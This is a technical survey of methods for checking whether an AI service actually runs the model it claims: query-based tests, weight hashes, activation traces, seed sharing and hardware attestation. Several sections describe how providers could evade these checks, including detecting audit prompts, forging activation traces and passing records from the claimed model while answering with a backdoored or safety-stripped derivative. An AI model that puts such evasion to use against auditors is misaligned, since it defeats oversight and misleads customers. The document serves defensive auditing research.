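The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed Qwen model. Qwen's published specifications for the newer model match those for the older one, which Unsloth reproduces in *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF*, a page for compressed copies. Both models have 27 billion parameters and 64 layers, represent each token as 5,120 numbers, use feed-forward stages 17,408 numbers wide and have a vocabulary padded to 248,320 tokens. Their attention heads also match in number and size, and their layers are in the same order.

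Hardware readings would therefore be unlikely to reveal the swap. It is less clear whether either model descends from the other. Qwen says Qwen3.8 is built on Qwen3.5's architectural foundation, but that wording doesn't establish whether training started from an earlier model's weights.

The releases differ much more on some tasks than on others. The newer model scores 42.2 on DeepSWE 1.1, a software-engineering benchmark, compared with 13.3 for the older one. On GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, the scores are 89.2 and 87.8. A customer who uses the model for long programming tasks could get much worse results after the swap, while one who asks science questions might not notice.

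The table gives the test's power when a provider sends some requests to the older model. The researchers collected the older model's answers from a third-party provider and the developer's own platform.

| Source and type of answers | 5% substituted, 200 requests | 10%, 200 requests | 10%, 400 requests | 25%, 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third party, short | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Developer, short | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
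| Third party, long | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Developer, long | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

More requests help considerably in the first three cases. In the fourth, power never rose above 0.07 at any tested rate, even with 400 requests. The developer's sampling settings may explain this. Qwen recommends choosing only from the 20 most likely tokens, which prevents the model from writing the very unlikely tokens that the test relies on. Those tokens matter because power at 10% substitution fell from 0.69 to 0.08 when the researchers scored the third party's long answers using only the 20 highest token probabilities.

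Other substitutes were much easier to detect. With 10% substitution and 200 requests, power was between 0.73 and 1.00 for smaller or mixture-of-experts models from the same family, and at least 0.99 for models from other families. A lightly fine-tuned copy of Qwen3.8 would probably be harder to detect than Qwen3.6, since the two releases differ by much more than a few hundred training steps. The simulations may slightly overstate power, because the honest answers in the mixed traffic came from the researchers' own copy of the model rather than a commercial endpoint.

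Earlier tests did worse under the same conditions. After the researchers recalibrated Gao and colleagues' matching test and Zhu, Ye and colleagues' rank test to the same pool of legitimate configurations, neither test had any power to detect 10% substitution with 200 short answers. The matching test had only two answers per prompt in the main comparison, but with its usual ten it still had no power when 25% of the answers came from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from a different family.

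These tests still have uses, because the result concerns partial substitution and a broad null. Both tests respond strongly to changes in temperature or penalties, so the auditor has to raise their thresholds until honest providers with unusual settings pass. A modest substitution then passes too. *API-TAIL* reports the same problem with its own method, which had zero power in three of the four main comparisons when run without the temperature adjustment. An auditor who can confirm the provider's settings can use a narrower null and recover some of the lost power.

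### What IRIS ignores and what it detects

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a different method, IRIS. The auditor first trains a classifier on short random strings, such as 16 random bits or eight random digits, generated by trusted endpoints for the claimed model and possible substitutes. The auditor then asks the endpoint being tested for the same kinds of strings, and the classifier scores how typical each one is of the claimed model. A string that is sufficiently unlike the claimed model's is called a *tell*.

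The proportion of tells also gives an estimate of how many requests go to the substitute. If the claimed model produces tells at rate α, the substitute at rate q and the endpoint at rate f, the estimate is

r̂ = (f − α) / (q − α)

Suppose 5% of the claimed model's strings are tells, compared with 60% of the substitute's. If 16% of an endpoint's strings are tells, it would be sending about 20% of its requests to the substitute. If the auditor doesn't know which substitute to expect, setting q, the substitute's tell rate, to 1 gives a lower bound on that share, here about 12%.

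IRIS is meant to ignore retuning of the same model, by which Zhang and colleagues mean changes to sampling temperature or reasoning effort. These changes leave the weights alone, so the term does not cover fine-tuning. They argue that a provider that charges by the token makes no extra profit from such changes. The table shows the results of audits with 80 requests, in which the endpoint made the same change on every request. The estimates are lower bounds.

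| What the endpoint served | Estimated share from another model | Audits that raised a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and settings | 0.01 | 0% |
| Same model, slightly different temperature | 0.04 | 8% |
| Same model, much higher temperature | 0.11 | 30% |
| Same model, temperature zero | 0.30 | 60% |
| Same model, different reasoning effort | 0.14 | 61% |
| Different base model | 0.53 | 78% |

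IRIS rarely flags small temperature changes, but its flag rates for larger changes are less acceptable. It flagged a change in reasoning effort almost as often as a different model. Zhang and colleagues point out that customers can see a change in effort from the answers' token counts, so an auditor could check for it separately.

The method is designed to detect changes in precision. The researchers compared 4-bit and 16-bit copies of Qwen3 models using strings of 16 bits and removed features that depend on length or formatting. Tells made up 35% of the 4-bit copy's strings for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 74% for the 1.7-billion model and 100% for the 4-billion model. Two 16-bit runs of the smallest model differed in only 3% of strings, so noise alone does not explain the 35%. Whether lower precision counts as substitution depends on the definition. *API-TAIL* includes some 4-bit weights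 in its pool as legitimate, so the two methods could give opposite verdicts on the same endpoint.

Zhang and colleagues also compared commercial providers serving the same open model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to quantisation and different GPU routines. In a related comparison of endpoints with different stated precisions, the provider changed whenever the precision did, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of precision from that of the provider. An auditor who used one honest provider as the reference for another would evidently raise many false alarms.

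None of these experiments compares a base model with a fine-tuned copy. The nearest evidence comes from 272 pairings of commercial models. The researchers set aside 54 pairings as too difficult to audit reliably. Many of those 54 paired closely related models, such as different sizes of Qwen3, or GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini. A lightly fine-tuned model would probably resemble its base even more closely.

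### When only some requests go to another model

Partial substitution dilutes the evidence. If a provider sends a random fraction r of requests to a substitute with distribution R, the customer receives answers from the mixture

Q = (1 − r)P + rR

For small r, the divergence between the claimed model and the mixture is approximately

D ≈ (r²/2) Σ [R(y) − P(y)]² / P(y), summed over all possible answers y

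Cutting r to a tenth reduces D to about a hundredth, so the best possible test needs about a hundred times as many answers. The yes-or-no example, with 50% for the claimed model and 60% for the substitute, shows how quickly the cost rises:

| Share of requests substituted | Overall rate of "yes" | Answers needed for 5% error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | About 265 |
| 50% | 55% | About 1,100 |
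| 10% | 51% | About 27,000 |
| 1% | 50.1% | About 2.7 million |

Detection is cheaper if the substitute sometimes writes answers that the claimed model almost never would. The sum in the formula then contains terms with a tiny P(y) in the denominator, and the approximation breaks down unless r is extremely small. A single such answer can be strong evidence. If a fraction q of the substitute's answers are tells and honest tells are negligible, the number of requests needed to see at least one is

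n ≈ ln(1/miss rate) / (rq)

With r at 10%, q at 50% and a miss rate of 5%, the auditor needs about 60 requests. Cutting r to 1% raises this to about 600, so the number grows as 1/r rather than 1/r². Zhang and colleagues prove that both patterns can occur, 1/r when tells are clear and 1/r² when the models are too similar to produce them. In one experiment with commercial models, the typical number of requests needed was 8 when 40% of traffic went to the substitute, 16 at 20%, 32 at 10% and 64 at 5%. Two copies of the same model at slightly different temperatures followed the 1/r² pattern.

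A test that fails an endpoint on a single tell requires good knowledge of the honest model, because tells must be so rare that an honest endpoint will probably produce none in the whole audit. Even if 3,000 reference answers contain no tells, the true rate could be as high as about 0.1%. The auditor can then send only about 50 requests before they can no longer guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. With 10,000 reference answers and no tells, the limit is about 166 requests.

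The version of IRIS that Zhang and colleagues tested most widely avoids this requirement by comparing the number of tells with an honest baseline, which makes it somewhat less sensitive. With 80 requests, and excluding the 54 difficult pairs, its average power was 0.11 at 5% substitution, 0.30 at 10%, 0.67 at 20% and 0.85 at 30%. The average false-alarm rate was 1.7%, but it reached 56% for one pair because the small sample used to set the baseline happened to contain no tells. A more cautious calculation lowered the worst false-alarm rate to 39%, but also lowered the power at 30% substitution to 0.78.

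When only some answers come from a same-architecture derivative, detecting it is likely to take many more answers, unless training has made its output distinctive. Gao and colleagues' test needed 250 answers, all from the derivative, to detect a lightly fine-tuned Llama slightly more than half the time. If only a tenth of the answers came from the derivative, the same test might need about 25,000. A derivative that writes long chains of reasoning or answers requests that its base always refuses would be much easier to detect, because even a few of its answers would stand out.

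### Changes that appear on few prompts

The calculations for mixed traffic assume that the provider chooses at random which requests to send to the derivative. A provider could instead use the derivative only for certain prompts, such as those about a particular company. It could also fine-tune a single model to behave differently on those prompts.

Suppose that two models differ on a fraction p of prompts and that one answer is always enough to reveal the difference. The chance that n random prompts all miss it is

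(1 − p)ⁿ

If only 1 in 10,000 prompts reveals the difference, an auditor who sends 1,000 prompts will miss it about 90% of the time. To find it with 95% probability, the auditor needs about 30,000 prompts. Repeating a small set of prompts doesn't help, because an auditor who asks the same 25 questions many times still has only a 0.25% chance of having included one that reveals the difference.

Sending 30,000 prompts is affordable, at about $1 to $23 based on the prices in *API-TAIL*, which paid between $0.007 and $0.155 for 200 answers. Identifying the altered answers is harder, because on average there would be only three among the 30,000. If honest z scores followed a normal distribution, a cut-off of 3 would also flag about 40 honest answers. The auditor could then send each flagged prompt again many times. If the prompt triggers the change, the altered behaviour will keep appearing, but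 if an honest answer was unusual by chance, most of the repeat answers will be ordinary.

An auditor who suspects a particular subject can save far more effort by writing prompts about it. If 1% of those prompts trigger the change, about 300 are enough for a 95% chance of detecting it. Journalists, competitors or customers who use a model for one specialised purpose may therefore notice a change that a general audit misses.

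The 30,000-prompt estimate assumes that the two models behave identically on all other prompts. Gao and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually affects unrelated prompts too, so the estimate is too high for many ordinary fine-tunes. It is realistic when a provider sends only selected prompts to the derivative and answers the rest with the original model.

Such a provider could also try to recognise audits and answer them honestly. Requests for random numbers are easy to spot. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple text classifier that recognised all 13 of their obvious requests for random strings and three of four disguised ones. A filter that inspected only the answers failed to catch random bits requested as part of a line in an imitation device log, and the bits still identified the model. A filter that could detect the purpose of the request would be harder to evade. The rank test and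 the method in *API-TAIL* avoid this problem by using ordinary user prompts.

### Changes that no efficient query test can find

Better prompts can't expose every hidden change. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for any method of training a classifier, a dishonest trainer can produce a version with a *backdoor* that no efficient tester can distinguish from an honest one just by sending inputs and observing outputs. The backdoor lets someone with a secret key change the model's answer to any input by modifying the input slightly.

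The theorem assumes that *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. Nobody has proved that they exist, although most cryptographers believe they do. "Efficient" means that the tester's computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In the language of hypothesis testing, the result is that

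power − false-alarm rate ≤ a negligible amount

where "negligible" means that the amount shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the problem's size. The tester may choose any inputs and adapt them to earlier answers. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the original and altered models disagree, so the 30,000-prompt calculation offers no help. The altered inputs are far too rare for random prompts to hit one.

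Goldwasser and colleagues state the theorem for classifiers, which assign each input to a category. A language model makes a similar choice each time it selects a token, so the result probably has a counterpart for text, but their proof does not cover a commercial chat service. The theorem also applies only to deliberately constructed changes, so it does not show how hard ordinary fine-tuning is to detect. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors a model learns from tampered training data lack this kind of protection from detection.

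The result also depends on limiting the tester's access, because the general construction isn't designed to hide the change from someone who can read the model's weights and code. For two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under further assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, that no efficient tester can tell whether the network contains a backdoor, even with a complete description of the network. But that tester has no trusted copy of the same network. An auditor who has both the served weights and the claimed model's weights can compare them number by number, and a single altered weight shows that they differ.

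## Checking activations, weight hashes and attested hardware

An auditor who sees only answers has to infer which model produced them. Only the provider can supply more direct evidence, such as a hash of the model's weights, a record of its activations, the random seed used for sampling, or a signed report from the hardware. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 50 defences for AI services and found that none of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider work without the provider's help.

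Some of these checks examine the stored weights, while others examine the computation or the text the customer receives. A provider can therefore pass some of them while answering with a derivative model.

### What a hash of the weights establishes

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. Changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated digest. With SHA-256, a common choice, the digest is 256 bits long, and two different files share one by chance with a probability of about 1 in 10⁷⁷. If a developer publishes the digest of a model's weights, an auditor who can hash the provider's copy has practically no chance of mistaking a derivative for the original, even if the derivative differs only by one step of fine-tuning or by a backdoor that no efficient query test could find.

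False alarms are a bigger problem, because the digest can change even when the model's behaviour doesn't. A provider might save the same numbers in another file format, split one file into several or store the layers in a different order. It could also reorder the neurons in a feed-forward stage and rearrange the next matrix to match, which changes the outputs only through rounding. The auditor can avoid most of these false alarms by agreeing on a standard order and number format before hashing. Quantisation changes the numbers themselves, so an auditor who accepts several precisions needs an approved digest for each.

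A copy with one extra training step and an unrelated model both fail to match the original's hash, so a hash can't show how close two models are or whether one descends from the other. Fingerprints that are meant to survive fine-tuning are used to show descent.

A hash also doesn't show which file answered a request. A provider could let auditors hash the original weights while using a fine-tuned copy to serve customers. To rule this out, the auditor has to verify that the hashed weights are the ones that produced the responses.

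### Committing to a computation

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes one way to make this connection. Its protocol uses a *Merkle tree*, which is built by hashing every item in a list, then repeatedly hashing the digests in pairs until only one, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the publisher to the whole list. To reveal an item later, the publisher supplies it along with the other digests needed to recompute the root, about 20 for a list of a million items.

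Before any audit, someone trustworthy publishes a commitment to the claimed model's weights. For each request, the provider records the *trace*, which contains every activation between the prompt and the output. The provider sends the auditor the output and the root of a Merkle tree built from the trace.

The auditor chooses a random path through the network only after this. The path starts at a random output neuron and moves back one layer at a time, to a random neuron that feeds into the current one, until it reaches the input. The provider reveals the weights and activations needed to check that path.

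For each neuron j on the path, the auditor checks that

aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ)

where aᵢ are the revealed activations of the neurons that feed into j, wᵢⱼ are the committed weights and φ is a fixed function. Suppose that two neurons with activations of 0.5 and 0.2 feed into a third, and that the claimed model's weights are 0.8 and 0.5. If φ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the third activation should be 0.50. A derivative whose first weight is 0.84 would produce 0.52, so the check would be off by 0.02.

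The provider has to commit first, because if it knew the path in advance, it could fabricate just those activations. Checking a whole path also works better than checking one random neuron. The researchers found that two models' activations typically differ only in the later layers, so a substituted model would often pass a single check in an early layer. Following the path back to the input confirms that the trace starts from the customer's prompt.

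The protocol has two practical limits for language models. The trace ends with the token probabilities, so it doesn't show how the provider chose a token from them. The provider also reveals some of the weights in every audit, which the developer of a closed model might not accept.

### Llama 2 against its chat version

Anchuri and colleagues tested the idea with Llama-2-7b-chat as the claimed model and its base, Llama-2-7b, which has the same architecture, as the substitute. The two models' 291 weight matrices had a mean relative difference of 0.052. The relative difference is the size of the change in a matrix divided by the size of the matrix, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The normalisation layers differed least, at 0.010, and the output layer most, at 0.124.

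The researchers ran both models on 25 token sequences and calculated a *separation value* for each layer:

s = |φ(aW) − φ(ãW)|

Here a and ã are the activations that enter the layer in the claimed model and the substitute, and W contains the claimed model's weights. The mean separation was 0.013 in the first of the 32 blocks, about 0.1 in the middle blocks and 0.267 in the last. The median was about 0.105.

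An auditor can interpret these numbers only by comparing them with the differences between honest runs, which the researchers didn't measure. They define correctness so that an honest trace must always pass, but their procedure for setting thresholds assumes a noise floor of 0.0001, which is probably too low. In the 16-bit format they used, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart, so rounding alone can move an activation in that range by up to 0.0005. In the coarser bfloat16 format, the spacing is about 0.008, more than half the separation in the first block.

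The separation value also differs from what an auditor would measure, because it applies the same weights to two different sets of activations and so includes differences that have built up over earlier layers. The auditor's check starts from the activations in the provider's own trace and measures only the discrepancy that arises in one layer. In the last block, that discrepancy could be much smaller than 0.267. Rounding errors from an honest provider would not build up either, which helps the auditor.

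The experiment is good evidence that an extensively fine-tuned chat model has different activations from its base, but it provides less evidence about light fine-tuning. In Chauvin and colleagues' benchmark, one step of full fine-tuning changed a small Qwen model's weights by about 0.000013. If a typical weight is 0.02, that is a relative change of 0.065%, or one eightieth of the difference between the two Llama models. If the separation shrank in proportion, its median would be about 0.001, close to the spacing between 16-bit numbers. This extrapolation from one model to another is rough, but it suggests that rounding noise could hide a very small change.

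In another test, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of an image classifier to tell cats from dogs. They trained both copies on the same cat photographs but different dog photographs. The lowest average separation along any path was 0.081, so even models trained for the same task had measurably different activations.

### What the trace protocol guarantees, and its cost

The formal guarantee applies only when a provider runs another model and submits that model's real trace, and the two models' outputs for the request differ by more than a chosen amount. If a derivative changes only a few rare answers, the guarantee doesn't cover the other requests, although the check might still detect different activations.

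A provider could also answer with the substitute and forge a trace to match the claimed model's weights. Anchuri and colleagues tried this for Llama-2-7b-chat by adjusting the input activations step by step to reproduce a chosen output. In about 3.5 million path checks, the separation never fell below 0.373. In a more aggressive attack, they swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens and searched for activations that would produce the altered scores. This reduced the minimum to 0.031, which still exceeds their assumed noise floor but is much closer to plausible rounding noise. They don't claim security against every forgery.

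If a provider alters only one neuron in a layer of N, a random path passes through that neuron with probability 1/N, so no test that samples one path can guarantee a higher detection rate. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, that probability is 0.024%, and the auditor would need about 12,300 independent paths for a 95% chance of detection. This limit matters for targeted forgeries, but if a provider submits a derivative's real trace, the trace will usually contain discrepancies at many neurons.

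The protocol takes little compute because it checks only a small part of the computation. Using Llama-2-7B on one consumer GPU, the researchers compared it with zkLLM, which proves cryptographically that the whole computation is correct.

| | Trace protocol | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the provider | 5.8 ms to commit, plus 0.007 ms for each opening | 388 s |
| Proof size | About 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
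| Time for the auditor | 12.4 ms | 2.36 s |

The trace protocol's figures are for one path. If the proofs simply added up, 12,300 paths would take about 42 gigabytes.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a way to settle disputes between two providers that give different outputs for the same model and prompt. Both commit to their traces, and a referee repeatedly halves the section in which they disagree until only one step remains. A trace with a million activations takes about 20 rounds. The referee then recomputes that step and accepts the provider whose value matches. The method assumes that honest providers compute identical numbers, but if they use different GPUs, their first disagreement might be only a rounding error.

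### Re-running the model on the finished text

An auditor who has the claimed model's weights and the compute to run them can compare activations more directly. The provider sends a compact record of its activations with each answer. The auditor then feeds the prompt and finished answer through a reference copy of the model and compares its activations with the record. The copy can process the whole text at once instead of producing one token at a time, so checking an answer is much faster than generating it.

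*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer once every 32 tokens. It uses large values because rounding affects them least. To save space, it encodes their positions and values as a polynomial. If there were only two activations, with value 5 at position 3 and value 13 at position 7, the line y = 2x − 1 would store both. The auditor finds the largest activations in the reference copy and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed to store the activations directly.

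A bfloat16 number has an *exponent*, which gives its power of two, and a *mantissa*, which places it on one of 128 steps between that power and the next. An answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 values have the wrong exponent. It also fails if the mantissas of the remaining values differ by a mean of more than 10 steps or a median of more than 8. The table shows how the exponent check worked.

| Difference between the provider and the auditor | Mismatched exponents out of 128 |
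|---|---|
| Different GPUs or software routines, same model | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid discussing homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

The method made no errors in these experiments, but the researchers chose the thresholds after analysing honest errors in the same experiments. The models compared were Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Gemma 2 9B and INTELLECT-1, which has a different number of layers from either Llama. No pair consisted of a base model and a derivative with the same architecture. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that slight fine-tuning updates are significantly harder to detect.

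Ten mantissa steps correspond to 4–8% of a value, depending on where it falls between two powers of two. A model would therefore probably pass these thresholds if fine-tuning changed its largest activations by only 2 or 3% and left nearly all of them at the same positions. A chat model and its base would be easier to distinguish if their final activations differed as much as those of the two Llama 2 models.

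*DiFR* describes a more sensitive alternative, Activation-DiFR. The provider and the auditor use the same random matrix P to compress each list of activations a into a few numbers:

f = Pa

The auditor then measures the distance between the provider's f and the reference copy's. Random projections approximately preserve distances, so a large change in the activations usually still shows after compression. *DiFR* reports an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit quantisation from two tokens, using 25–75% less data than TOPLOC needs for the same accuracy.

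The method was less sensitive when the provider and auditor used different hardware. To detect 8-bit storage of keys and values in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the auditor needed 0.28 bytes per token when both used an H200 GPU, but 7.25 bytes per token when the provider used an A100 and the auditor an H200. The main experiments tested quantised models but not fine-tuned ones.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) suggests that activations contain enough information to identify fine-tuned copies. The study used LoRA to fine-tune two copies of the same model on different random subsets of data, then trained a simple classifier to tell the copies apart from their activations. The classifier's AUC was 0.99–1.00 from layer 1 onwards in all five architectures tested. It needed labelled examples from both copies,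 but an auditor with a reference copy may not, because the auditor can compare that copy's activations with the audited model's on the same text.

### Answering with one model and recording another

These records show that the claimed model produces certain activations when it reads the text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could generate an answer with a derivative, run the finished answer through the claimed model and send the auditor the resulting activations, which would pass the check.

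*DiFR* argues that this defeats the purpose of substituting a cheaper model, because the provider still has to run the claimed one. That argument is much weaker for a same-size derivative, which a provider is unlikely to choose to save money. The false record is also fairly cheap to produce. Reading a finished text is often three to five times as fast as writing it, so the extra pass would add about 20–33% to the cost of generation. A provider might well pay that to hide that a model's safety training had been removed.

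TOPLOC is better suited to settings where the main concern is that someone will save computation. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used it while training a reasoning model on answers generated by computers that the developers did not control. Validators checked some of the records at random, which was up to 100 times faster than generating the answers. Computers received rewards for passing and penalties for failing. The validators checked the sampling separately, because it could not be verified from the activations alone.

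### Sharing the random seed

Token-DiFR, the second method in *DiFR*, checks the choice of each token. Serving software commonly chooses a token by adding a random number gᵢ to each score zᵢ and taking the token with the highest total:

zᵢ + Tgᵢ

T is the temperature. The random numbers come from a starting value called a *seed*, so an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce them. If the auditor also has the claimed model, the next token is almost completely predictable.

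In the earlier three-token example, the claimed model's scores were 2, 1 and 0, and fine-tuning raised the second to 1.5. Suppose the random numbers are 0.9, 1.6 and 0.3, and the temperature is 1. The claimed model's totals are 2.9, 2.6 and 0.3, so it chooses the first token. The derivative's totals are 2.9, 3.1 and 0.3, so it chooses the second. The auditor expects the first token but receives the second, and records a discrepancy of 0.3, the gap between the claimed model's totals for those two tokens.

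With these scores, the two models would choose different tokens about 10% of the time. If rounding alone caused mismatches on 2% of tokens, an auditor who knew the seed could count mismatches and would need about 90 tokens to keep both error rates at 5%. Without the seed, even the best possible test would need about 220. Knowing the seed helps more when the change to the model is small, because the mismatch rate falls in proportion to the change, while the divergence D falls with its square. If the change is small enough, though, rounding causes more mismatches than the derivative does.

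In *DiFR*'s experiments, more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched exactly. The method detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, but needed about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit storage of keys and values. The main experiments also covered wrong seeds, wrong temperatures and sampling bugs, but not fine-tuned weights. A derivative that changed the scores as much as 4-bit quantisation did would probably be about as easy to detect.

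Legitimate differences in serving software also complicate this test. When the researchers ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on Hugging Face's software, it differed from the reference about as much as a copy with 8-bit keys and values did. They left those runs out of their honest set.

A major advantage of this method over activation records is that the provider can pass only by returning almost exactly the text that the claimed model would have written with that seed. A derivative would pass only if it made the same choices nearly every time. A customer can also check the specific answers that matter most, so the provider can't rely on an auditor choosing the wrong prompts.

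Few outsiders can use this method on ordinary traffic, because it requires the model's weights, details of the provider's sampling software and a provider that accepts seeds. At temperature zero, the random term disappears, so the auditor can check an open model without a seed. But a dishonest provider could serve the claimed model only for those requests. The researchers also haven't tested the method with speculative decoding.

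### Signed reports from trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor can sign an *attestation report* about the software inside this environment. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The customer sends a new random number, and the processor returns it in a signed report with a hash of the code and configuration loaded at launch. The customer checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the hash is on a trusted list. The customer also checks that the random number is the one just sent, which prevents the provider from replaying an old report.

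Language models also need protection on the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a customer using Nvidia's Blackwell systems receives one report covering the software on the main processor and another from the GPU. The hardware encrypts the connection between the two processors and protects the weights, prompts and activations while they are in use.

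The launch measurement doesn't automatically include the model. In Cai and colleagues' system, it covers the core of the operating system and the initial start-up files. Those files contain a program that checks the rest of the disk, and the inference program then checks the hash of the weights. Customers can inspect the inference program's source code to confirm that it does this. The inference program also creates its own encryption key, so customers can verify that they are connected to the protected software and not to another server.

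Even a valid report may provide little information about a specific answer. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) points out that ordinary attestation certifies the installed software, not what the device computes later. The paper recommends a stronger form, *proof of execution*, in which the hardware signs a statement that a particular program turned a given input into a given output. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies the same principle to a language model, using a signed record that links the model, input, system prompt and answer.

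That system serves a base model with an adapter, and its digest covers both. If the digest covered only the base weights, a provider could load a different adapter and the digest would stay the same. The system calculates the digest once at start-up and reuses it for every answer, so customers have to trust that nothing can change the weights in memory afterwards. The software running inside the protected environment is therefore as important as the signature. Proposed attestation standards may eventually specify what an attestation report should cover.

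If the hardware and software work as intended, hardware attestation is the strongest available evidence that a provider is running specific weights. It doesn't depend on differences in the models' behavior, so it can rule out a derivative that differs by a single weight. But it shifts trust from the provider to the chip maker, the people who reviewed the software and whoever published the list of approved hashes. Someone who extracted a signing key from a chip could also sign false reports.

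The evidence is also weaker for closed models. Anyone can calculate the hash of a public model, but customers can't independently confirm which hash belongs to a private one. Cai and colleagues suggest checking that the same model name always corresponds to the same hash. This would reveal an unannounced update, but not whether the developer had used the wrong weights from the start.

The cost of protection appears manageable. Cai and colleagues measured it for Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 GPU:

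| Measurement | Simultaneous requests | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Total tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 |
| Total tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 |

Throughput fell by about 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64, which is more relevant to a busy provider. Producing the reports also takes time. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that attesting the application took about 1% longer than attesting the processor and GPU alone.

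### Fall Risk AI's activation measurements

The company Fall Risk AI argues in *Agent Identity Is Not Model Identity* that providers authenticate files, credentials and software agents without verifying which neural network computes the answers. It has applied for patents on methods that identify a network from the geometry of its activations during an ordinary run.

In another 2026 technical note, the company reports three attempts to substitute a model on a live endpoint. The relevant credentials and file checks remained valid each time, but the activation measurement detected all three substitutions. Each check took 5.7–6.7 seconds on one A100 GPU with the model already loaded. The company's summary doesn't identify the three pairs of models, so the result can't be counted as evidence about same-architecture derivatives. Three detections in three attempts are also compatible with a true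 detection rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence, and they don't measure how often the method would flag an endpoint where no model had been substituted.

Two of the company's other papers deal more directly with derivatives. One title describes the response to reasoning distillation as "family-dependent", and the other calls the removal of safety training a "model-identity failure". A third paper, *The Deformation Laws of Neural Identity* (2026), distinguishes structural measurements of activations from functional measurements of output. According to its abstract, structural measurements are specific to each model but remain stable under training that doesn't damage the model, while functional measurements transfer to a student through distillation and fade with further fine-tuning.

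If the structural measurements barely change during fine-tuning, they could help show where a derivative came from, but that stability would also make it harder to tell the derivative from its base.

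## Tests of descent and what distillation does to them

Most fingerprints detect fine-tuning poorly because their designers want them to survive it. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) explicitly aim for a similarity score that is high for models from the same family and low for models from different families, with a threshold in between. A base model and its fine-tuned copy should therefore both score above the threshold.

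*AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this goal. It runs a model on pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "never" and "always" in a sentence about parallel lines, and records how the model's attention shifts. It then compares these shifts with another model's and gives identical patterns a score of 1. Six models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B scored between 0.986 and 0.999, including one trained on about 700 billion further tokens, while unrelated families scored below 0.22. Vicuna's score of 0.999 is good evidence that it came from Llama 2, but it hardly helps a customer tell which of the two is answering.

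The same pair of models can therefore pass a descent test and fail an identity test. If a provider claims to serve Llama-2-7b, the four possible combinations look like this:

| | Identity test finds no difference | Identity test finds a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Descent test finds a relationship | Llama-2-7b itself | Llama-2-7b-chat |
| Descent test finds no relationship | A freshly initialised student that imitates Llama-2-7b almost perfectly | OpenLLaMA |

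The table assumes that the identity test has enough power to detect the difference.

### Matching weights that someone has disguised

Comparing two weight files number by number would expose most fine-tuned copies, because fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly. But a dishonest developer can rewrite the weights without changing the answers. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, work out which disguises are possible for the query and key matrices of the attention stage. If W is the original matrix, the copy's matrix has the form

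W′ = U W P D / c + E

P reorders the numbers in each token's list, D flips some of their signs, and c rescales them. U rotates the queries and keys. E contains all the changes from further training.

The rotation works because attention compares a query with a key by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products. The query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) give 3 + 2 = 5. A quarter turn changes them to (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), which give 2 + 3 = 5 again. Every entry has changed, but the model behaves as before. Llama's way of encoding word order restricts which rotations a copier can use, but still allows some.

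Zeng and colleagues first undo the reordering and the sign flips. Each model has an embedding matrix that turns tokens into lists of numbers, with one column for each position in the list. The researchers compare every column of one model's matrix with every column of the other's, using only tokens in both vocabularies, and find the one-to-one matching with the greatest total similarity. The matching gives P, and the sign of each matched pair's similarity gives D.

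Next they compare the query and key matrices using *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, which ignores rotation and scale. If X and Y are the two matrices after matching, with one row for each position in the token's list, then

CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) × tr(LL)), with K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ after centring

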